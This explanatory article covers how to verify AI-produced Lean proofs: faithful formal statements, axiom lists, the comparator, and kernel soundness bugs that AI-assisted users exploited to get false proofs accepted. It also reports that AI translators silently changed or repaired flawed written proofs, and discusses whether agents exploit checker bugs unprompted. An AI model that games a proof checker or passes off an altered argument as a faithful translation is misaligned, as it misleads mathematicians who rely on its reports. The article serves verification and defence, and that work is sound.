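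In Paper 194 of the release, for example, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The conjecture compares the multiplicities of two related rings. A ring's multiplicity is a number that measures how complicated the corresponding space is near a point. The claimed proof covers rings of any dimension, characteristic and residue field. But the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, rather than the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls that corollary "already an impressive achievement", but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would think the kernel had checked Lech's conjecture.

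Another mathematician, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. The hypothesis concerns how to describe the shapes of spaces algebraically. Subtracting Buzzard's 38 from 290 leaves about 250 papers whose Lean code at least appears to state the main theorem, fewer than the 300 formalized main results reported in the press in October.

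### How often formal statements are wrong

Even specialists who write formal statements slowly and by hand make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months stating the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean, without proofs. The team, which included Buzzard, reviewed every statement in depth and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models' audit revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements.

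In seven other papers, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption. One of these theorems bounds a positive number above by a multiple of log ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because log 1 is 0, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. Human readers fill in conditions like this without noticing, and most of the seven omissions were just as trivial. The team fixed all the errors before publishing its collection in August 2026, and nobody had found another by early October.

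The papers came from a pool of 207 in the *Annals*. The team judged that for only 40 of the 207 did Mathlib have every definition needed to state the main theorem. For 30, writing the missing definitions would be a major research project. An AI company that announces a result in one of those areas will probably have to write its own definitions.

Browning and colleagues count 511 corrections merged into the Formal Conjectures collection by October 2, 2026, when it had 3,604 statements. The paper *Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 of the corrections by cause and attributes 87% to the translation into Lean. Nearly half involved a missing hypothesis, a wrong "for all" or "there exists", or a similar slip. Another 35% came from misunderstanding how Lean represents things, such as its natural numbers, where 3 − 5 equals 0. Misplaced brackets caused a few more, and most of the rest came from unwritten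 conventions or faulty sources.

The highest published error rate is for miniF2F, an older collection of olympiad-style problems that developers use to test AI provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements, and many of the problems were easier in Lean than in the original contests.

There is less evidence about statements written by AI. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had a person compare seven successful AI formalizations with their sources, and three did not match. One covered only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem, another had a `sorry` in its central definition, and the third used a trivial event and a trivial probability measure. Seven formalizations are too few to give a reliable mismatch rate, especially since the researchers had chosen their model for its performance on the papers that supplied the four faithful statements.

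*LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The gap is large because the system kept rewriting a translation until it compiled. In 12 cases this repaired a small mistake by the student, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. An AI system that formalizes its own flawed theorem could likewise produce a true statement close to the false one it announced.

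These rates measure different things, and none applies directly to OpenAI's release. Human reviewers also miss unfaithful translations. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of 227 textbook theorems, most of the human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

### How to read a formal statement

A reader can start with the main theorem and replace each name in it with its definition until only familiar terms remain. In Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem*, this takes three steps. `FermatLastTheorem` means that `FermatLastTheoremFor n` holds for every n ≥ 3. `FermatLastTheoremFor n` is defined as `FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n`, which means that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all non-zero natural numbers a, b and c. Only the last definition contains the condition that rules out zero, so a reader who stopped earlier could not tell whether the statement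 had Buzzard's error.

The next step is to test small cases, including 0, 1 and the empty set, and especially cases where the answer is known. Fermat's equation has solutions for exponents 1 and 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5², so the property that it has none should fail for both. *Documentation Verification Report* lists Mathlib's proofs that it does. Trying x + 1 would have been enough to show that the polynomial definition was wrong.

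The reader, or an AI model working for the reader, should also look for a shortcut that proves or disproves the whole statement. Browning and colleagues asked their models to do this, because an easy proof or disproof of a hard theorem usually means that the Lean statement is wrong. Programs can search for counterexamples and for hypotheses that nothing satisfies, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that many defects still can't be found without understanding what the statement means.

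One way to check a new definition is to prove facts that must hold if it is right. More than a third of the entries in Formal Conjectures are tests and basic facts of this kind. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the expected order. A matching order isn't always enough, since two of the infinite families contain different groups of the same order. Höhn tells these apart by counting the types of elements that give the identity when applied twice. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's versions of the 15 sporadic groups are the same as Höhn's, a mistake would have to be in both libraries to go unnoticed.

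Statements that use definitions already in Mathlib are safer, because experts have reviewed those definitions and other theorems depend on them. Statements about whole numbers and simple operations are safer still, as *OEIS Open* (2026) notes of its conjectures about integer sequences. If a theorem needs new definitions, it helps to have the theorem's author or a specialist confirm their meaning. Browning and colleagues wrote to authors when a paper was unclear, and Bloom reviewed all 18 of the AI-written statements in FrontierMath Erdős.

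This work is best done before anyone has a proof. Formal Conjectures already had a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomial maps, when an AI-found counterexample appeared in July 2026. The people who formalized the counterexample could use that statement instead of writing one to fit their result. Once there is a trusted statement, a comparator can test whether a proof proves exactly that statement.

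## Does the Lean proof hold? Compilation, axioms and checkers

Once a reader trusts the formal statement, software can do most of the remaining checking. How much checking is needed depends on where the proof came from. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes but are sincere attempts to prove the theorem, from malicious ones, which mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. This is a precaution, because someone who hasn't read the code can't tell which kind it is.

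### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a file, it runs the tactics and the kernel checks the results. In an editor, a double blue check mark then appears beside each theorem the kernel has accepted. Compilation exposes unfinished proofs, tactics that fail, and tactics that build a faulty term.

A tactic is a program that can do more than build proofs. It could delete files, or tamper with the software that performs later checks so that their results could no longer be trusted. A careful checker therefore compiles unfamiliar code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read and change.

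Buzzard describes on Xena how he checked that Anthropic's Fermat code compiles. His own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled. Few mathematicians have a computer like that, so few can repeat even this basic check for the largest proofs.

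Check marks alone are weak evidence that a stranger's proof is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a bug outside the kernel. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

### Gaps and extra axioms

The check marks also appear beside a theorem that cites an unproved lemma:

```
theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := by
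  sorry

theorem three_eq_two : 3 = 2 :=
  two_eq_three.symm
```

The proof of `three_eq_two` swaps the sides of `two_eq_three`, which is a valid step, so Lean reports no problem with it. Lean does warn about the `sorry` in `two_eq_three`, but in a large project the warning may concern a file the checker never opens.

Searching the files for the word `sorry` takes seconds. But it also finds harmless uses, such as comments and drafts of unrelated theorems, and it misses proofs that are incomplete for another reason. It is better to have Lean list everything that the main theorem assumes:

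```
#print axioms three_eq_two
-- 'three_eq_two' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean treats every `sorry` as an appeal to an axiom named `sorryAx`. The command follows the theorems that a proof cites, then the theorems that those cite, and so on, so it finds a gap at any depth. For a complete proof, the list should contain nothing except Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so a proof can replace one with the other. Lean's tutorial calls this propositional extensionality.
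- `Quot.sound`: if a mathematician decides to treat certain objects as the same, as a clock face does with 1 and 13, they become equal in the new collection.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection has at least one member, a proof can pick one without saying how to find it. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* describes the result as a term "magically constructed" from the proof that one exists.

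These axioms appear in ordinary mathematics. An example in Lean's manual rounds a whole number up to an odd number, and the proof that it works uses all three axioms.

Any other axiom on the list is an assumption that somebody added. It may be a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet, in which case the new result is conditional but still useful. It may also be the hardest part of the claim. An assumption written into the theorem's statement as a hypothesis doesn't appear on the list, so only someone who reads the statement will notice it.

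In Lean versions up to 4.28.0, the list of axioms can also contain `Lean.trustCompiler`. This means that the kernel accepted the result of a calculation done by compiled code without checking it. According to the manual, this is generally safe inside well-tested tactics. But independent checkers cannot recheck such a proof, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

The three standard axioms could still be a problem if, combined with Lean's rules, they led to a contradiction. Werner's work on translating between type theory and set theory, together with work by Mario Carneiro, shows that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if set theory is, where set theory means the usual axioms plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (extremely large infinite sizes). In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) went further and proved that Lean and this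 strengthened set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in the strengthened set theory, and set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for decades without finding one. A programming mistake in the kernel is a much more likely source of a false theorem.

### The comparator

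A file can pass all the checks described so far and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose its main theorem is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. If the file redefines "prime" to mean any whole number above 1, the theorem is trivial, because an even number n above 2 is n/2 + n/2. The kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would look normal.

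The comparator catches this by starting from a statement that the checker supplies. According to leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), the documentation from Lean's developers, the checker writes the theorem in a trusted file, the challenge, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The AI's file, the solution, must contain the same theorem with a real proof. The comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, exports the results to a simpler format, and checks that every definition the statement uses is the same in both, so it would reject the file with the altered primes. It also confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the checker has allowed, and runs the exported proof through the kernel, where the code that produced it cannot interfere.

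The guarantee holds only if the solution is the only file that the AI or its developers control, and the person checking the proof has not compiled it before, since compiling it could have altered the challenge. Someone who downloads an AI's code and compiles it first to see whether it works has already broken the second condition. Testing a separate copy on an isolated machine avoids the problem.

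An earlier edition of Lean's manual reserved the comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. By November 2026, the manual recommended it for every proof that might be malicious, and so for every unreviewed proof by AI. Its "gold standard" included both the comparator and external checkers. Lean's developers had already planned to add other kernels to protect against bugs in the official one, and several such bugs became known in the summer of 2026.

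### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The disproof was nevertheless invalid because it relied on a soundness bug in the kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

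Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same bug could have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The comparator on its own would not have caught the bug, because it used the same kernel, and the July 28 release notes confirm that the bug got past it (Lean, 2026).

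The kernel and nanoda failed for unrelated reasons. The kernel did not check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check elsewhere, and Kumar's file exploited both omissions. Nanoda's developers had already received a report of their bug and fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

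De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because getting both kernels to accept an invalid proof took two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both. A second checker is much less useful if it inherits the original's mistakes. Lean4lean, a checker by Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had adapted that part of the code from it.

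Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the Collatz bug, because an earlier stage of Lean makes the check that the kernel was missing. An honest author was therefore very unlikely to prove a false theorem by accident. Some people proposed restricting the Lean features that had let the file bypass the earlier stage. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker would have other ways to bypass that stage, and the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof wherever it comes from.

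### The bug hunt

The Collatz bug was one of at least two found that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22. According to the Lean (2026) notes on that fix, his bug could not be used to get a false proof past the comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's AI to search the kernel for more mistakes. This is how nanoda did on the Collatz bug and on those that Selsam reported:

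| Problem | Release with the fix | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Collatz bug | July 28 | Yes, but not the week-old version |
| Six further mistakes in the kernel | August 10 | Yes, all six |
| A flaw in how the kernel reuses earlier results | September 14 | Yes |
| A missing check in the kernel | September 14 | No |
| A memory error in Lean's runtime | September 14 | Unaffected |

The six mistakes varied in seriousness. The Lean (2026) release notes of August 10 classify three of them as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug, and report no known danger from the other two. Only one of the six could make a comparator that relied on Lean's kernel alone accept a false proof.

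The three problems fixed in September could all lead to a proof of `False`. One was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, rather than in the kernel. It was exploitable only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, and it did not affect nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime. But according to the Lean (2026) notes of September 14, nanoda accepted a false proof based on the missing check. The developers believe that lean4lean did not share that bug. All three problems required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from strangers but hardly at all to mathematicians who compile their own work.

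### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the Collatz episode as evidence against independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Paulson first objects that an independent checker needs a complete record of the proof, which takes up a great deal of memory when the proof is long. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case yours breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. Systems like Isabelle don't need the record. Their programming language allows only the kernel to create theorems, so if a theorem exists, the kernel has checked every step of its proof.

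Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for recursive definitions and data types, and the Collatz bug was in that part. In Isabelle and HOL Light, which was used for most of the Kepler proof, developers derive such definitions from a few basic principles outside the kernel. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in it can't create a false theorem. Paulson recommends HOL Light or the related HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

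Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six further mistakes. These catches are examples of what Paulson had never seen, at least where the mistake could let a false proof through. But Selsam was looking for mistakes on purpose, so these examples are weaker than one in which nanoda exposed a false theorem that mathematicians had started to believe. Nanoda also missed one of the problems fixed in September, which was not among these six.

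Past errors are a reason to use several backup checkers that have little in common, rather than just one. Lean4lean appears to have been unaffected by the bug that made nanoda accept an invalid proof. The runtime error did not affect nanoda, but it may have affected lean4lean, which is written in Lean.

Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still holds, because it is about preventing bugs rather than catching them. Lean's developers seem to partly agree, since Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels and on a plan to renovate the existing one. But moving to HOL Light would not help someone who has to check an AI's Lean proof today if it depends on Mathlib.

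### Checkers that come with a proof

Testing can find bugs in a checker, but only a proof about the checker can show that it has none. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years, and after the Collatz bug Breitner looked for a faster way.

On July 30 he asked Anthropic's Claude to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. He kept one component, which rebuilds complicated data types from simpler ones. It later caught two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built by exploiting the flaw in how the kernel reused earlier results.

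Con-leche, which Lean's developers released in October 2026, doesn't have to justify each step during a check, because one proof, completed in advance, covers everything it can accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner.

The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set, and each term of that type corresponds to a member of the set. A proof of `False` would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can never accept such a proof, as long as the set theory is free of contradictions.

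That last condition is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof of this kind must assume something from outside the system.

There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If the kernel has another bug, the proof could in principle be wrong. But the bug would have to affect this particular proof, and anyone can recheck it with a kernel that has different code. As with any Lean theorem, a person also has to confirm that the formal statement about con-leche means what its developers say it means.

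The extra assurance does not make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche carries out 0.69 times as many processor instructions as the official kernel.

### What con-ron adds

The theorem about con-leche applies to its source code, but running the program also depends on a compiler and Lean's runtime. A bug in either could make con-leche accept a false proof even though the theorem is true. The runtime error that Selsam reported shows that this is a practical concern, as do bugs in old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean has required a newer version since September because the old ones could produce wrong results in rare cases.

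Con-ron is a Rust version of con-leche. Breitner used AI to translate the program, then used Aeneas, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. Because the two programs use different compilers and runtimes, the same compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to make both accept an invalid proof.

The two programs are not fully independent, because con-ron copies con-leche's method and relies on the same theorem. If that theorem guarantees less than people think, both programs could make the same mistake. Nanoda is still useful, even though nobody has proved it correct, because its design is separate.

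Someone who runs con-leche and con-ron together still has to trust that:

- the set theory behind the model has no contradictions;
- Aeneas represents the Rust program correctly;
- the software that exports the proof does so faithfully, and the sandbox isolates the code;
- the two compilers and runtimes do not fail in the same way;
- the computer's processor and memory work properly.

Running the checks on a second machine guards against a passing hardware fault.

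Claude, an AI model, wrote much of this software, but the proof about con-leche covers the code regardless of who wrote it. Instead of trusting Claude, users have to trust that the statement is right and that Lean's kernel checked its proof correctly. An AI-written checker without such a proof would deserve much less confidence.

### Running every checker at once

Users no longer have to set up each program separately. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel, without the rest of Lean. With `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of risking a wrong answer. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree.

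De Moura writes that the current method of exporting and rechecking proofs does not scale to the largest projects. He mentions the Fermat proof, which has 13 million lines, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, which has more than 50 million. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that can process a project in stages instead of starting again after every change.

### Do AI systems exploit bugs on their own?

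Some Lean users worried that an AI agent given a hard theorem might look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. On December 3, 2026, Breitner called this concern theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

Breitner helps maintain Lean and reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug, so he would probably have heard of a clear case. But his observation is weaker evidence than a systematic search, because a successful exploit might go unnoticed. The summer's bug hunt also showed that AI models can find such bugs when people ask them to. Lean users can test old proofs by re-exporting them and running the current checkers, which should reject any proof that depended on a bug the developers have fixed.

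## Does a Lean proof show that the written proof is right?

Companies often publish two proofs of the same theorem, a written one for people and a formal one for Lean. If the formal statement is right and the checkers accept the formal proof, the theorem is true. The written proof may still be wrong, because Lean checks only the formal one. Hales's team openly formalized a revised version of the Kepler proof, but an AI system that translates a proof into Lean may revise it without anyone noticing. Unnoticed changes matter to mathematicians who want to teach the written argument, adapt it or borrow one of its lemmas.

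### How a translator can repair a proof

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes how AI systems usually produce these formal proofs. The system starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof. It uses the written proof as a guide to write Lean code, then tries to compile the code. If Lean reports an error, the system revises the code and tries again, until it compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. Nobody compares the resulting Lean proof with the written proof during this process.

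If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation will contain it too, and Lean will reject the translation. The system can then finish only by changing the argument. Any translation that Lean accepts must therefore be unfaithful when the written proof is wrong, which is when the author most needs to know about the mistake.

One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that neither factor is negative. But multiplying out gives

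(x − 1)(x + 1)² = x³ + x² − x − 1,

which has two wrong signs. At x = 0, for instance, the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. The statement about the factors is false too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is

(x − 1)²(x + 1) = (x² − 2x + 1)(x + 1) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is true because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument as Lean code that compiles. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. An author who checked only that the code compiled would leave the faulty proof in the paper.

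A translator can also replace a correct argument with a different one. If A is a square table of real numbers that is symmetric about its diagonal, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that all the non-zero entries of A are on its diagonal. These diagonal entries are the eigenvalues of A, and the trace of A² is the sum of their squares. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and shows that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the original entries of A.

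The table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The written proof adds their squares, 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof adds the squares of the entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are correct and the Lean one is simpler, but Lean has not checked the written proof's change of coordinates. The evidence is two single exchanges with a chatbot, so it shows that such substitutions happen but not how often.

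### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can stop being smooth after a finite time, which is called "blow-up". On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen in the version of the problem that allows an outside force. It published a 166-page paper and more than 423,500 lines of Lean, according to Villatoro's *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (2026).

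OpenAI describes the code as containing "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which covers the results but not necessarily the arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues found two intermediate results that differ from even the closest theorems in the Lean code.

The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions, N is the rate of change along a fixed slanted direction, and φ is the unknown function. The lemma limits the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m. In the paper, this requires a limit on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean theorem requires a limit up to order m + 5.

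Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), where a larger |k| means a higher frequency. Apart from a constant, solving for φ means dividing the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never zero for the waves in F, because √2 is irrational, but it can be small, such as about −0.03 for k = (12, −5). Dividing by it can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). That leaves terms of about 1/|k|³, which have a finite sum over all pairs k. The Lean proof uses one more derivative of F and gets terms of about 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite.

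Both calculations work, so this mismatch is no reason to doubt the paper's lemma. It may not affect the main proof either, since F has derivatives of every order. But the paper's lemma reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, so the Lean theorem doesn't prove it. Someone who needs the four-derivative version for another proof has to rely on the paper's short argument.

The second mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows that two solutions must have the same velocity. One step limits the effect of the pressure in a region of size R. The two bounds are:

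| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)] |

Here C is a constant, B measures the difference between the two velocities in the region, and A measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Once the brackets are multiplied out, the last terms agree but the first terms differ, and there is no obvious way to derive the paper's bound from the Lean one.

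The bounds differ because the two proofs use different arguments. The paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation, which requires an extra derivative and so introduces A. This is a sensible choice for a system that has to prove every theorem it uses, but it means that Lean did not check the paper's argument. The Lean bound is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment.

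GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in just over three minutes when Bastounis and colleagues asked it about the relevant part of the proof. They then compared the two versions by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They did not count how many of the paper's lemmas match the code. They predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, based only on a preliminary look.

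### What people made of the mismatch

The Lean proof establishes its formal theorem whether or not the paper uses the same argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen said, "Nor do we say that it is correct" (quoted in Reed, 2026, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*).

That headline overstates the finding. Reed also concludes that people must check the Lean proof before anyone treats the result as settled, but it is the written proof that still needs a referee. Lean accepted the whole proof containing the lemma with m + 5, so the extra derivative caused no trouble in that proof.

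In a Lean proof, people need to check only the final statement and its definitions. A badly chosen lemma elsewhere in the code may be useless, but it can't make a false theorem pass. Villatoro, who writes a Spanish science blog, argues instead that one conceptual error anywhere in the Lean code would ruin the proof, and that only a well-funded team of mathematicians could validate it. That would be a reasonable worry about a written proof of that length.

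His comments on the paper are more useful. He read all 166 pages twice and found the ideas convincing but the explanation incomplete in several places. He is sure that AI wrote the paper after the formal proof, without access to the messages that some 10,000 AI agents had exchanged during 88 hours of work. If he is right, the paper is an unfaithful summary of the code. Whether or not he is right, a reader can't assume that Lean has checked a particular line of the paper.

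Circelli told reporters that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". It can replace most of a referee's work in checking that a theorem is true, but not the referee's reading of the paper, unless someone also shows that the formal proof follows the written one.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfectly reliable translator would have to solve a problem even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

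A textbook might pick an equation from a long list and define n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is 2x = n, the smallest such number is 1, so r is 1/2 and both sides equal 9/4. But if the equation is x + y = n, there is a solution for every n, such as x = n and y = 0. The number that the textbook defines then does not exist, so r is undefined and the remark does not refer to any number.

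Lean can accept a translation of the remark anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore make n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean would confirm that 4 = 4.

A translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal has to determine whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. For a single value of n, a program can search for a solution, and whether the search ever stops is a halting question. Even a machine that could answer every halting question would never finish trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on if every n had a solution. The theorem shows that, with nine or more unknowns besides n, no other method would let such a machine settle every equation on the list. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition makes the problem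 harder, without limit.

This worst case rarely arises in ordinary papers, because authors seldom define a number this way without proving that it exists. A practical translator that met such a definition could ask for a proof that the number exists, or add its existence to the formal statement as an assumption. People have no general method for deciding these cases either, yet they formalize a great deal of mathematics faithfully. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which had nothing to do with whether a number exists. They more likely occurred because the formal proof only had to compile.

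Bastounis and colleagues call building a trustworthy translator a major open problem, though they don't conclude that it is impossible, and they plan further papers about it. Their best evidence that it is hard in practice is Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, announced in spring 2026. Meta reported 45,000 verified Lean declarations, but a Lean user who examined one book, for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had left most of the checking for faithfulness to other AI models.

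### Making Lean follow the text

Faithful translation works better when a system is designed for it. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, built a system called Pistis and tested it on the 92 propositions in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*.

One of them states that a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C has equal sides AB and AC. Euclid supposes that AB is longer and marks a point D on it so that DB equals AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two matching sides with equal angles between them, so they are equal. But DBC is only part of ACB, which is a contradiction. A Lean proof can skip this argument and instead match the triangle with its own mirror image, and the kernel treats the two proofs as interchangeable.

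Pistis first divides Euclid's text into pieces that each make one claim, then writes formal versions of the claims in the same order. Human experts check that these versions are faithful to the text. AI then fills in the proofs, but it may not change the outline and must use each cited proposition where Euclid does. If the AI can't prove a claim, Pistis tries to prove the opposite or looks for a counterexample, so that an error in the text is exposed rather than repaired.

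The method found at least 52 gaps, including two citation mistakes in the translated text. Mao and colleagues point out that no formal proof can be completely faithful to the written proof, because it must supply steps that the author left out. Euclid's proofs are also short, and experts had to approve the outline. Nobody has shown that the method would be practical for 166 pages of analysis.

*FaithSieve* (2026) states that a Lean check is strong evidence about a written step only if the code makes the same inference and expresses the same claim. Even systems that check step by step raise false alarms. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs that people wrote while using *LeanSide* to be fully correct. The system marked 11 of these 56 as containing an error and four as incomplete, so authors would have had to investigate objections to more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

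### Three results in order of digestion

A faithful formal proof can still leave people without an explanation. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge and his collaborators announced three results, which Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed by how well people had "digested" them, starting with the best understood:

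| Result | What people could read that day |
|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | A human-readable proof |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations | A paper with a broadly clear strategy, still in need of a proper write-up |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

All three results came with Lean proofs, so the order reflects understanding rather than certainty. Both fluid results are "unforced", meaning no outside force acts on the fluid. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the second as stronger than OpenAI's September result.

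The Navier–Stokes paper ranks above the Riemann proof because experts recognised its strategy. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Mathematicians had thought such an approach might work, so they can follow it before they have every detail.

A first look at the code for the Riemann hypothesis suggested only which fields the proof uses. They include the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to understand the proof, but notes that they can at least ask its human author.

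### Why a check is not enough

After OpenAI's September announcement, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. That month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, launched a declaration that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

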